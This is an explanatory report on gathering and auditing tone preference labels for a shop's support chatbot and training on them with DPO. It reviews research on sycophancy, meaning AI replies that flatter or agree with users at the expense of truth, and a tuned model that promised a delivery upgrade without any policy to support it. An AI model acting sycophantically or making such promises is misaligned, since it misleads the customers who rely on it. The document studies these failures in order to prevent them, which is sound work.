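Asking a labeller why she chose a reply may not help much. The reasons participants gave matched the qualities they perceived far more closely than they matched the measured features of the text. Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. The shop will probably learn more by asking labellers whether they like short replies than whether they value clarity.

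### Agreement and truth

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They had a language model describe each pair by 23 features, then used the features to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

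For each of 266 misconceptions, they then had crowdworkers choose between a reply that convincingly agreed with the user's mistake and one that corrected and explained it. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and a user who did might choose the sycophantic reply more often.

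The form of the correction also affected scores from the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, whose training data included human labels. The model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply. This suggests that a fuller reply such as B may do better against C than the bare refusal in A does.

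More recent evidence points to a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge to grade how much replies in three preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries.

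Much of that preference was harmless because the user was right. On factual claims that the judge considered valid, the differences were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. On invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences between datasets partly to who chose the replies and what they were asked to do. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since the datasets also contain different messages and replies. If they are right, the shop can reduce the problem through its choice of labellers and instructions.

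Ruth's message contains no false claim, so C isn't sycophantic in quite this sense. If she had falsely written that she bought the jacket three weeks ago, a reply that went along with her would be sycophantic. C is tempting because it gives her good news, and none of these studies tested a welcome but false promise of money.

The benefit of checking is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues prevented people from looking things up, while Hosking and colleagues told the people finding errors to look things up. Neither team compared the choices of people with and without access to the facts on the same pairs, which is the test the shop would most like to see.

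### What labels on replies A to D would show

The shop can make six pairs from its four replies. Suppose that warmth adds w to a reply's Bradley-Terry score, following the policy adds p, and promising money adds m. This assumes that warmth is worth as much in a refusal as in a promise, which may not be true, and it counts any effect of length as part of warmth. The invented votes from earlier, 75 in 100 for B over A and 60 in 100 for C over B, give w = 1.10 and m − p = 0.41. The other votes follow:

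| Winner and loser | Gap in scores | Votes for winner | What the label is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | w | 75% | A taste for B's tone, or for its length | Whether either reply is right |
| C over D | w | 75% | The same taste | Whether anyone noticed that both are wrong |
| C over B | m − p | 60% | The pull of good news against the policy | Whether the labeller checked the policy |
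| D over A | m − p | 60% | The same pull, between curt replies | Whether the labeller checked the policy |
| C over A | w + m − p | 82% | Tone and good news together | Which of them decided it |
| B over D | w + p − m | 67% | Tone, partly offset by good news | Whether correctness played any part |

In the last row, labellers prefer B, the warm, correct reply, to the curt, wrong one by two to one, but only because B is warmer. When tone is equal, these labellers lean towards the wrong answer. This row is the easiest to misread because B has everything the shop wants, so the label seems to reward correctness as well as warmth.

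More votes on these replies can't separate p from m, because both correct replies refuse the refund and both wrong ones promise it. A gap of 0.41 fits labellers who ignored the policy and mildly liked the refund (p = 0, m = 0.41) just as well as labellers who cared a lot about the policy but liked the refund even more (p = 2, m = 2.41).

A customer who writes on day 20 would separate them, provided the labellers can see the date and the policy. She is entitled to a refund, so the correct reply now also gives the good news, and it scores p + m higher than an equally warm refusal. About 60 in 100 labellers who ignored the policy would choose the correct reply, compared with nearly 99 in 100 who cared about the policy.

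## Collecting and auditing tone labels

The votes on Ruth's replies were hard to interpret because the shop asked one question about replies that differed in several ways. The shop can avoid most of this trouble by choosing suitable labellers, removing factual differences from each pair and asking narrower questions. Then it can test the labels for any remaining problems.

### Choosing the labellers

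Customers are the natural choice, since the shop wants to know how they will react. The shop would do better to pay a panel of past customers to compare replies than to rely on ratings from live conversations, where a customer sees only one reply and may not rate it. *What sentiment analysis can't see*, a 2026 study of 70,000 support conversations, comes from a company whose customers can rate an interaction from 1 to 5. Such a rating reflects money as well as tone. It can also reward flattery, which OpenAI suspected had happened after it added users' thumbs-up ratings to a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

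Brand editors know the tone guide and will probably apply it more consistently, but they are expensive and may favour whatever sounds most like the brand. Support staff would spot the false promise in C at once, but they have written so many refusals that A may no longer sound curt to them.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Everyone answered the same questions, such as whether a reply would make the person feel understood. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions. But on six of the nine questions in one part of the study, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had shared the problems. Kumar and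 colleagues warn that the crowdworkers and the people who had shared the problems may have given similar ratings simply because both were generous, not because they judged the replies the same way. Even so, the shop shouldn't assume that a trained editor would judge tone the way Ruth does.

Editors could work from a written summary of what customers want, and such preferences seem fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to PRISM participants after nearly two years and showed them their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. This figure probably overstates the stability, because agreeing with an old statement is easier than coming up with it again.

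A sensible arrangement has staff check the facts, a customer panel judge tone, and editors word the questions. The panel need not cost much. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) paid people $12 an hour to compare replies. Each text comparison took 79 seconds on average and so cost about 26 cents. At that rate, three labels on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $790 before any platform fees. An editor paid $48 an hour would cost four times as much at the same speed.

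### Removing factual differences

Before the panel sees a pair, a staff member should check both replies against the order and the policy, because the panel can't be relied on to catch errors. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss many errors in confident replies. The checker lists every fact, promise and next step in each reply, and edits the replies until the lists match.

Small differences are easy to miss. Reply B asks for Ruth's size, which saves her a message, but A doesn't. A labeller might prefer B for that reason alone. Adding "Which size do you want?" to A removes the difference. In reply C, the checker replaces the promise with an offer to exchange the jacket. This makes C almost the same as B, so the shop can drop C.

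People can match facts reliably when the facts are definite. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), two annotators judged whether 50 pairs of answers to financial questions were equivalent and agreed on all 50. Support replies are often vaguer. "The money should reach you this week" and "Allow five days" might be the same promise or different ones, depending on the day of the week.

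### Wording the questions

For a matched pair, the shop can ask the labeller, "Which tone would you rather receive?" The labeller should be able to call either reply much better or slightly better, or say there is no difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a scale like this, and people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 usable judgements, or 18%. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, people who called a pair of text replies a tie had rated them an average of 3.3 points apart on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 41.7 points when they picked a winner. So ties seem to be real judgements, and forcing labellers to choose would add nearly random labels to the data.

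Labellers may also find that a question doesn't apply. Kirk and colleagues let PRISM participants answer "N/A" when they rated particular qualities of a reply. Chen and colleagues report that, in conversations on topics the participants chose, 21% of the answers about whether a reply reflected their values were "N/A".

Correctness needs a separate question from tone. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had people compare pairs of texts separately on instruction-following and writing quality. The shop could do the same with correctness and tone, but two questions on one form won't fully separate the judgements if a first impression influences both answers. It is safer to give the questions to different people.

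The form should show the replies in random order. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated the second reply slightly higher, but they cite earlier work in which the first had the advantage, so the shop can't simply subtract a standard correction. The shop also has to convert each click on "left" or "right" back into the reply it refers to before comparing labellers, or people who agree will seem to disagree.

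Another option is to ask what is wrong with a reply instead of which reply is better, as Cheng (2026) proposes in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*. Choosing the better reply combines many qualities in a single judgment, whereas Cheng argues that faults are separate and that someone else can check them. Cheng presents no new experiments and concedes that this approach may not work for appropriate tone.

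The question works well for C and for the rude reply about counting to 30, but badly for A, which isn't the reply the shop wants even though it has no obvious fault. Faults of tone also depend more on the situation than Cheng's examples do.

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that asking about something visible matters more than asking about faults. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses. Experts had a median agreement of 0.69 both on whether a supporter gave unsolicited advice, a fault, and on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, a merit. Their median agreement was only 0.49 on whether the supporter dismissed someone's emotions, a fault that takes more interpretation to judge.

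The shop can use both kinds of question. Labellers first tick any faults from a short list, such as "blames the customer" or "ignores the complaint", with "none" as an option. Then they say which tone they prefer. The ticks help explain the choice, which still records a preference when neither reply has a fault.

### What 70% agreement means

Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 pairs and choose the same reply in 70. Some of that agreement is luck. If their choices are balanced, meaning that each picks either reply half the time, two people clicking at random would agree on 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

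κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly labellers split their choices. If both labellers choose the longer reply 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²), so 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

The shop can also estimate how often one label is right, where "right" means choosing the tone that most customers would prefer. Suppose that every label has the same probability p of being right, and that labellers make their errors independently. Two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the formula is the same as for one person's repeated choices:

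p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

This gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority of three is right when at least two of the labels are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.91

Three labels per pair would raise the accuracy from 82% to 91%, and five would raise it to 95%. These gains would justify the extra labels if the assumptions held.

The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.18, because labellers who are usually wrong agree with each other as often as labellers who are usually right. This is a minor problem for tone if the panel resembles the shop's customers, because the panel's usual preference is then the right answer by definition. It is a serious problem for correctness, because voting strengthens a bias that most labellers share, even though it reduces independent errors. Suppose labellers compare a warm but wrong reply with a curt but correct one, and 60% prefer the wrong one. A majority vote of three labellers will favour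 it 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), a vote of five 68%, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

Kumar and colleagues similarly found that averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't bring them as close to the experts as the experts were to each other. An hour of training didn't close the gap for another group either.

Another weak assumption is that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose everyone agrees on 40 of the 100 pairs and people are evenly split on the other 60. Two labellers would then agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, as before, but extra votes would not help with the 60 split pairs. The shop can tell whether the pairs are equally hard or a mixture like this one by collecting five labels for each pair in a sample. About 22.5% of the pairs should split three to two if every label is right 82% of the time, compared with 37.5% if the pairs follow the 40/60 mixture.

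### Published agreement figures

A kappa of 0.40 is fairly ordinary for judgements of this kind, although it sounds poor. *MATE* (2025) had two annotators mark stylistic features in 200 chatbot responses. In *Incongruent Positivity* (2025), annotators chose which of two supportive replies would bring more emotional relief. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were in form and in meaning.

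| Judgement | Measure | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of a response | Kappa | 0.87 | *MATE* |
| Whether a response contains markers of agreement | Kappa | 0.40 | *MATE* |
| Emotional relief, mild concerns | Kappa | 0.96 | *Incongruent Positivity* |
| Emotional relief, severe concerns | Kappa | 0.57 | *Incongruent Positivity* |
| Empathy, between experts | Weighted kappa, median | 0.58 | Kumar and colleagues |
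| Empathy, crowdworkers against experts | Weighted kappa, median | 0.33 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Similarity in form | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* |
| Similarity in meaning | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.33 | *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* |
| Quality of a text reply, one person's rating | Intraclass correlation | 0.24 | Broukhim and colleagues |

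These measures differ, so only large differences between rows mean much. People agree well on features they can point to in the text, and less well on what the text means or how it would feel to receive it. The gap between mild and severe concerns suggests that the shop should calculate agreement separately for different kinds of message, because good agreement on messages about late refunds may hide poor agreement on those about bereavements.

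Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported raw agreement of 73% to 77% on summaries and 63% on helpful and harmless replies. If choices were split evenly between the two options, 63% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.26 and labels that are right about three-quarters of the time.

Their own measure, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies themselves, as opposed to the raters and random noise. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

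kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.24, averaging three raters' labels gives a reliability of 0.49, and averaging nine gives 0.74, the value Broukhim and colleagues found with about nine raters per reply. The shop can't afford nine labels on every pair, but it could collect nine on each pair it plans to use for testing.

### Planted pairs

A planted pair has a difference that the shop put there deliberately. The shop writes pairs with a warm wrong reply and a curt right one, then hides them among the ordinary pairs to learn whether its labels can serve as evidence of correctness. Some of the wrong replies can offer money, but others should make different errors, such as giving too short a delivery time or saying that a jacket is waterproof when it isn't. The labeller can see the policy and the order, so she has a fair chance to notice the error.

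The test needs a question such as "Which reply should the shop send?" If the question is instead "Which tone is warmer?", a labeller who picks the warm but wrong reply has answered correctly.

Say 50 people each label one planted pair, and 30 of them favour the warm wrong reply. That is 60%, with a 95% interval of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50)

or about 46% to 74%. The interval includes 50%, so it doesn't settle whether majority voting would reduce these errors or multiply them. With 120 of 200 labels, the share is still 60% but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, and the shop can conclude that voting would make things worse. Even the smaller test is enough to reject the labels as a record of correctness, because labellers who checked the policy should hardly ever choose the wrong reply.

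The formula assumes that the labels are independent. Two hundred labels from ten people would mostly reflect those ten people's preferences. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) ran a related test in which 80 participants each completed five surveys, choosing between a falsehood and an uninformative truth. They preferred the falsehood in 273 of 400 answers, or 68%. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 64% to 73%. If each person's five answers had been identical, there would be only 80 independent observations and the interval would be 58% to 78%, which is still above 50%.

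Those people may not have been fooled. When the researchers later asked them whether particular sentences in their preferred version were true, those who had preferred the falsehood answered correctly 85% of the time. People are also less likely to prefer a true answer if it is uninformative, so the shop's correct replies should at least tell the customer what she can do next.

Planted pairs can also check the tone question if the two replies are equally warm but only one is correct. Tone labels should then split roughly evenly or come back as "no difference". If they favour the correct reply, labellers are letting correctness affect their judgement of tone. If they favour the wrong one, labellers are probably judging it warmer because it gives more welcome news.

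### Repeated pairs and swapped order

The shop should show each labeller some pairs again after several days. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did this with the order of the responses reversed, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This is reassuring, but the raters were judging similarity, which may be easier than choosing a favourite. On the shop's scale, one point could be the difference between a slight preference and none.

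If the shop reverses the order of every repeated pair, a changed answer could mean that the labeller wavered or that they favour one side of the screen. The shop can distinguish the two by repeating half the pairs in the original order and half in the reverse order. If labellers make the same choice 85% of the time in the original order but only 70% in the reverse, position is affecting some of their choices.

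Repeats also help show whether labellers who disagree have settled views or waver, as with the 75 votes for B. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with wavering by testing its models only on pairs where people had called one reply "much better". The shop should be careful about doing this, because the difference between two decent replies is often slight. It would be left with pairs in which one reply is plainly rude, and its chatbot probably has little left to learn from those.

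Some inattentive labellers will remain, and a few pairs with an obvious answer can catch them. Broukhim and colleagues included a pair in which one reply was nonsense, and 5 of the 53 people in the text group preferred the nonsense. A pair of identical replies also works, since the only sensible answer is "no difference".

### Length, emoji and formatting

Labels can pass all these tests and still reward the wrong feature. If people reliably prefer longer replies, they will agree with each other and repeat their choices. A logistic regression can look for this. For each pair, P is the probability that the labeller picks the left reply, and each feature is the left reply's value minus the right's:

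ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × words + b₃ × emoji + b₄ × formatting

Here warmth is 1 if only the left reply was written to be warm, −1 if only the right one was, and 0 otherwise. The constant b₀ measures any preference for the left side of the screen. Each labeller makes many choices, so the uncertainty calculation should group the choices by labeller, as Chen and colleagues did.

Suppose the shop finds b₁ = 0.50 and b₂ = 0.03, with no effect from position, emoji or formatting. Reply B is warm and 20 words longer than A, so its predicted lead is 0.50 + 20 × 0.03 = 1.10. This is about ln 3, the log-odds corresponding to its 75 votes in 100. More than half the lead comes from length. If the two replies were equally long, only about 62 people in 100 would choose B.

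Warm replies tend to be long, so the regression can separate warmth from length only if the data contain short warm replies and long curt ones. The shop may have to write these itself. A short warm reply to Ruth might be "Sorry, it's past 30 days! Happy to swap it. Which size?" A long curt one might be "The refund period is 30 days from the date of purchase. That period is over. A refund is therefore not available. An exchange is available. State the size that you require."

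Chatbot Arena uses regressions of this kind to adjust its rankings. When Arena controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for emoji and for each reply's tone, as classified by a language model. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena cautions that the analysis is observational, so the very positive replies may also have been better answers.

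Other data show weaker or different effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which replies people chose. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits a set of labels rewards, found that votes in general arena data didn't appear to favour politeness, although votes in other datasets did. In a small human check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), 57% of 60 verdicts favoured the formatted version, but the sample was too small to rule out an even split. The shop therefore has to run the regression on its own labels instead of borrowing a correction from another dataset.

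The regression also depends on how well a program measures each feature. A program can easily count words, but formality is harder to measure. The two annotators in *MATE* agreed closely on which responses were formal, but a list of formal expressions matched their judgement with a kappa of only 0.36. If the shop wants to include formality, a person should label it.

### What to do with the labels

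Labels can still be useful after a poor result. The right treatment depends on the cause, as it does for the types of rating that Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish.

| Result | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers agree, repeat their choices and pass the planted pairs | A shared preference | Keep |
| The planted pairs show that labellers often favour warm wrong replies | They overlook errors or prefer good news | Use for tone only, on pairs with matching facts |
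| Two labels to one, and labellers waver on repeats | A slight difference in tone | Relabel with more people, and record "no difference" if the split remains |
| Labellers repeat their own choices but disagree with each other | Different tastes, or different readings of the question | Rewrite the question, and keep the labels by customer group if the disagreement remains |
| Choices change when the order is swapped | A preference for one position | Relabel, with each reply first half the time |
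| Length predicts choices better than warmth does | Labellers reward length | Relabel with replies of similar length |
| Labels about tone favour the correct one of two equally warm replies | Correctness affects the judgement of tone | Rewrite the question, and ask different people about correctness |
| The checker finds a factual difference after labelling | The pair mixes tone with content | Discard the label, correct the reply and relabel |
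| A labeller prefers nonsense or sees a clear difference between identical replies | Inattention | Discard that person's labels |

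## Training directly on preference pairs with DPO

After the audit, the shop has pairs of replies that state the same facts, with a tone label on each pair. DPO is the simplest way to train on them because it only requires computing each reply's probability under the model being trained and under the reference model.

DPO trains on these probabilities with a formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the goal of RLHF. The derivation shows what the method assumes.

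### From the goal to the loss

Call the customer's message x and a reply y. The chatbot in training gives that reply with probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). RLHF looks for the chatbot that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the chatbot for differing from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the replies the chatbot writes. It is 0 when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

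To find the best chatbot, put both terms under one average. The goal becomes

−β × average of log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) )

The expression π_ref · exp(r/β) isn't yet a set of probabilities, because it needn't add up to 1 over all replies. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The goal is now to maximize β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the chatbot, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when π = π*, so the best chatbot is π*. This solution is often written as π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Each reply's new probability is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows with its reward.

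Suppose the reference model answers Ruth with A half the time, B 30% and C, the false promise, 20% of the time. The invented votes from earlier give rewards of 0 for A, ln 3 for B and ln 4.5 for C. With β = 1 the factors are 1, 3 and 4.5, and lowering β to 0.1 raises each to the tenth power.

| Reply | Reference model | Best chatbot, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (curt, right) | 50% | 22% | 7% | 0% |
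| B (warm, right) | 30% | 39% | 37% | 3% |
| C (warm, wrong) | 20% | 39% | 56% | 97% |

At β = 0.1, the ideal chatbot sends C about 38 times as often as B, although only 60 people in 100 preferred C. A small β turns a modest majority into near certainty, which is a good reason to have removed C from the tone pairs before training.

The next step is to solve for the reward. Taking logarithms gives

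r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every reply the chatbot could possibly write, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same message. The term β log Z(x) is in both, so it cancels. If y_w is the chosen reply and y_l the rejected one, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(β × margin), where

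margin = [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The margin is the chosen reply's gain in log-probability minus the rejected reply's gain. Training adjusts the chatbot to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The reward has dropped out, but the Bradley-Terry assumption that all labellers share one set of scores hasn't.

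Rafailov and colleagues also tested DPO on sentiment, which is close to tone. They had GPT-2-large continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive of two continuations. At every distance from the reference model, DPO's continuations scored higher on the classifier than those from PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Because the classifier's choices were correct by definition, the test doesn't show how well DPO handles noisy human labels.

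### Choosing β

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. The usual advice is to lower β for a larger change and raise it for a smaller one, as the table above suggests. This advice assumes that training reaches the best possible chatbot for the chosen β, but a real run may stop well short of it.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also affects the size of each training step. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −β × σ(−β × margin), or −β/2 at the start, so dividing β by ten divides the initial slope by ten. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model at a fixed learning rate with several values of β. The model moved furthest from the reference at β = 0.002 and less far at 0.01, as expected, but it hardly moved at much smaller values. He used a plain optimizer; the more common AdamW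 partly hides the effect. If lowering β makes no difference, it is probably better to try a higher learning rate before concluding that the labels are at fault.

The loss can't be used to compare runs with different values of β. A margin of 20 gives a loss of 0.127 at β = 0.1 but 0.598 at β = 0.01, even though the chatbot has changed by the same amount.

### How the chosen reply can become less likely

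Training starts with the chatbot identical to the reference model. The margin is then 0, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Here are two ways in which it might fall at β = 0.1:

| | Chosen reply's log-probability | Rejected reply's log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +5 | −15 | 20 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −5 | −25 | 20 | 0.127 |

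The loss is the same for the last two rows. In the third row, the chatbot has become about 148 times less likely to write exactly the reply that people chose (e⁵ ≈ 148). This may be less serious than it sounds. If the reply is 40 tokens long, each token has become about 12% less likely on average, and the chatbot may be saying the same thing in other words.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the main account of this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and call it likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen replies while the loss also falls. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to replies as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

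They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. Both training answers meant no, so the difference between them had little to do with saying no.

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in a larger experiment. They wanted two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests more often, so they generated two replies to each request and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%.

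This should worry the shop, because it has just paid to make both replies in each pair agree on the facts. A and B both refuse the refund, so training on thousands of such pairs could, by the same mechanism, move some probability towards replies that grant it. Nobody seems to have tested this on tone pairs, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general chat training, since DPO has worked well there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier work found DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. A support reply has features of both chat and mathematics, because many wordings of B would do but only one answer about the refund is right.

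Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose replies are similar inside the model. As a model reads a reply, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, at each token. Let S_w be the sum of these lists for the chosen reply and S_l the sum for the rejected one. Their score is

CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. In their tests, pairs with higher scores lowered the chosen replies' probabilities more. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other didn't predict the fall, so the shop can't find the risky pairs by looking for shared words.

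The rejected reply was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, while the chosen reply tended to be longer in low-scoring pairs. Choosing B over A is therefore fairly safe by this measure, but it may teach the chatbot to write more. Pairs in which a short warm reply is chosen over a long curt one separate warmth from length, but they are riskier.

### Remedies for the falling probability

Razin and colleagues' remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. A shop with 1,000 labelled pairs would be left with 50 to 150 after filtering, so it may prefer to add data instead. It could add pairs in which B beats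 C because a staff member checked the policy, and pairs from day 20 in which the reply granting the refund wins. These would teach the chatbot to distinguish the two answers about the refund without teaching it to refuse everyone.

Other remedies change the loss. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) compared several in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, using a 410-million-parameter model trained on 5,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the gradient from a rejected reply once that reply is already very unlikely. IPO and Cal-DPO aim at fixed targets instead of an ever larger margin, and DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected reply throughout. The table gives changes in log-probability.

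| Method | Margin | Chosen replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Plain DPO has nearly the largest margin, but also the steepest fall in the log-probability of the chosen replies. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which introduced the method of that name, reports that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected replies on test data too.

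However, keeping the chosen reply likely doesn't guarantee better writing. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), plain DPO had a win rate of 16.8%, while Cal-DPO had 7.5% and DPO with an added term for the chosen reply's likelihood had 8.5%. This one number isn't enough for the shop to choose a method.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss follows not only from the RLHF goal but also from a weaker one, which penalises drift only on replies that appear in the pairs. If some unseen reply would earn at least as much reward, the chatbot that best meets this weaker goal gives every reply in the pairs at most 37% of its original probability. Their remedy, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio π/π_ref for each reply, so if a chosen reply's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens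 the pull back towards the reference model.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with SquaredPO, and GPT-4 compared each version's summaries with those of the untrained model. After one epoch (a full pass through the data), DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO 50.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four epochs, DPO won only 34.7%, while SquaredPO won 51.0%. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen replies that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three. Chosen replies also lost probability under SquaredPO, but less.

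None of these methods is an established replacement for DPO. The easiest precaution is to record the chosen replies' log-probabilities during training and to stop early. The shop should also read what the chatbot writes. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that accuracy in predicting preferences doesn't by itself establish that a model's own replies have improved.

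### OpenAI's support-tone example

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) works through a case much like the shop's. OpenAI has since announced in its DPO guide that it is winding down the service used in that example, but readers can still study the method closely in the published code.

In an OpenAI example, an invented company called Good Vibes Corp wants an energetic and very friendly support assistant. OpenAI started with ten customer questions and had GPT-4.1 mini write related ones until there were 500. The same model then answered each question twice. OpenAI told it to make the chosen reply "outrageously friendly" and the rejected one terse, with "no empathy or politeness". No person compared any replies. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 mini on 400 of the pairs for two epochs at β = 0.1, although the same page recommends starting at around 1. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, scored replies to 50 test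 questions from 0 to 4, and training raised the mean by 0.45 from 2.525.

The chosen and rejected replies differ in much more than friendliness. In the pair that OpenAI prints, a customer asks when a gadget will arrive. The chosen reply has 48 words, four emoji and four exclamation marks. The rejected reply is "Provide your order number for delivery status." The chosen reply also lets the customer give an email address instead of an order number, which is a difference in service. Training on such pairs cannot separate the differences the company cares about from the others.

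The judge's instructions reward the same cues. A warm reply earns 3 points if it has an emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase, and only 2 if it is polite and positive without them. The gain of 0.45 could come from 45 in every 100 replies moving from 2 points to 3 just by adding an exclamation mark. The gain may well reflect a real improvement in tone, but we can't tell from the score whether more than the punctuation changed.

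The judge did not score accuracy separately. The word "correct" appears only in the description of a 1-point reply, and the judge had no company policy to check answers against. OpenAI shows one test question, in which a customer asks about upgrading to faster delivery while a package is still being processed. The original model answered that this depends on the store's policies and that many stores allow it. The tuned model had no store policy on which to base an estimate, but it wrote that "there's a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed".

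In other respects the tuned reply is better. It is shorter (47 words against 63) and has no emoji. The original model had also suggested contacting the store's customer service, which makes little sense coming from the store's own assistant. One example can't establish that DPO caused the extra confidence, but the data makes it plausible, because the chosen replies came from a model that was told to be enthusiastic and had no policy to consult. A judge looking for energy would be unlikely to penalise that confidence.

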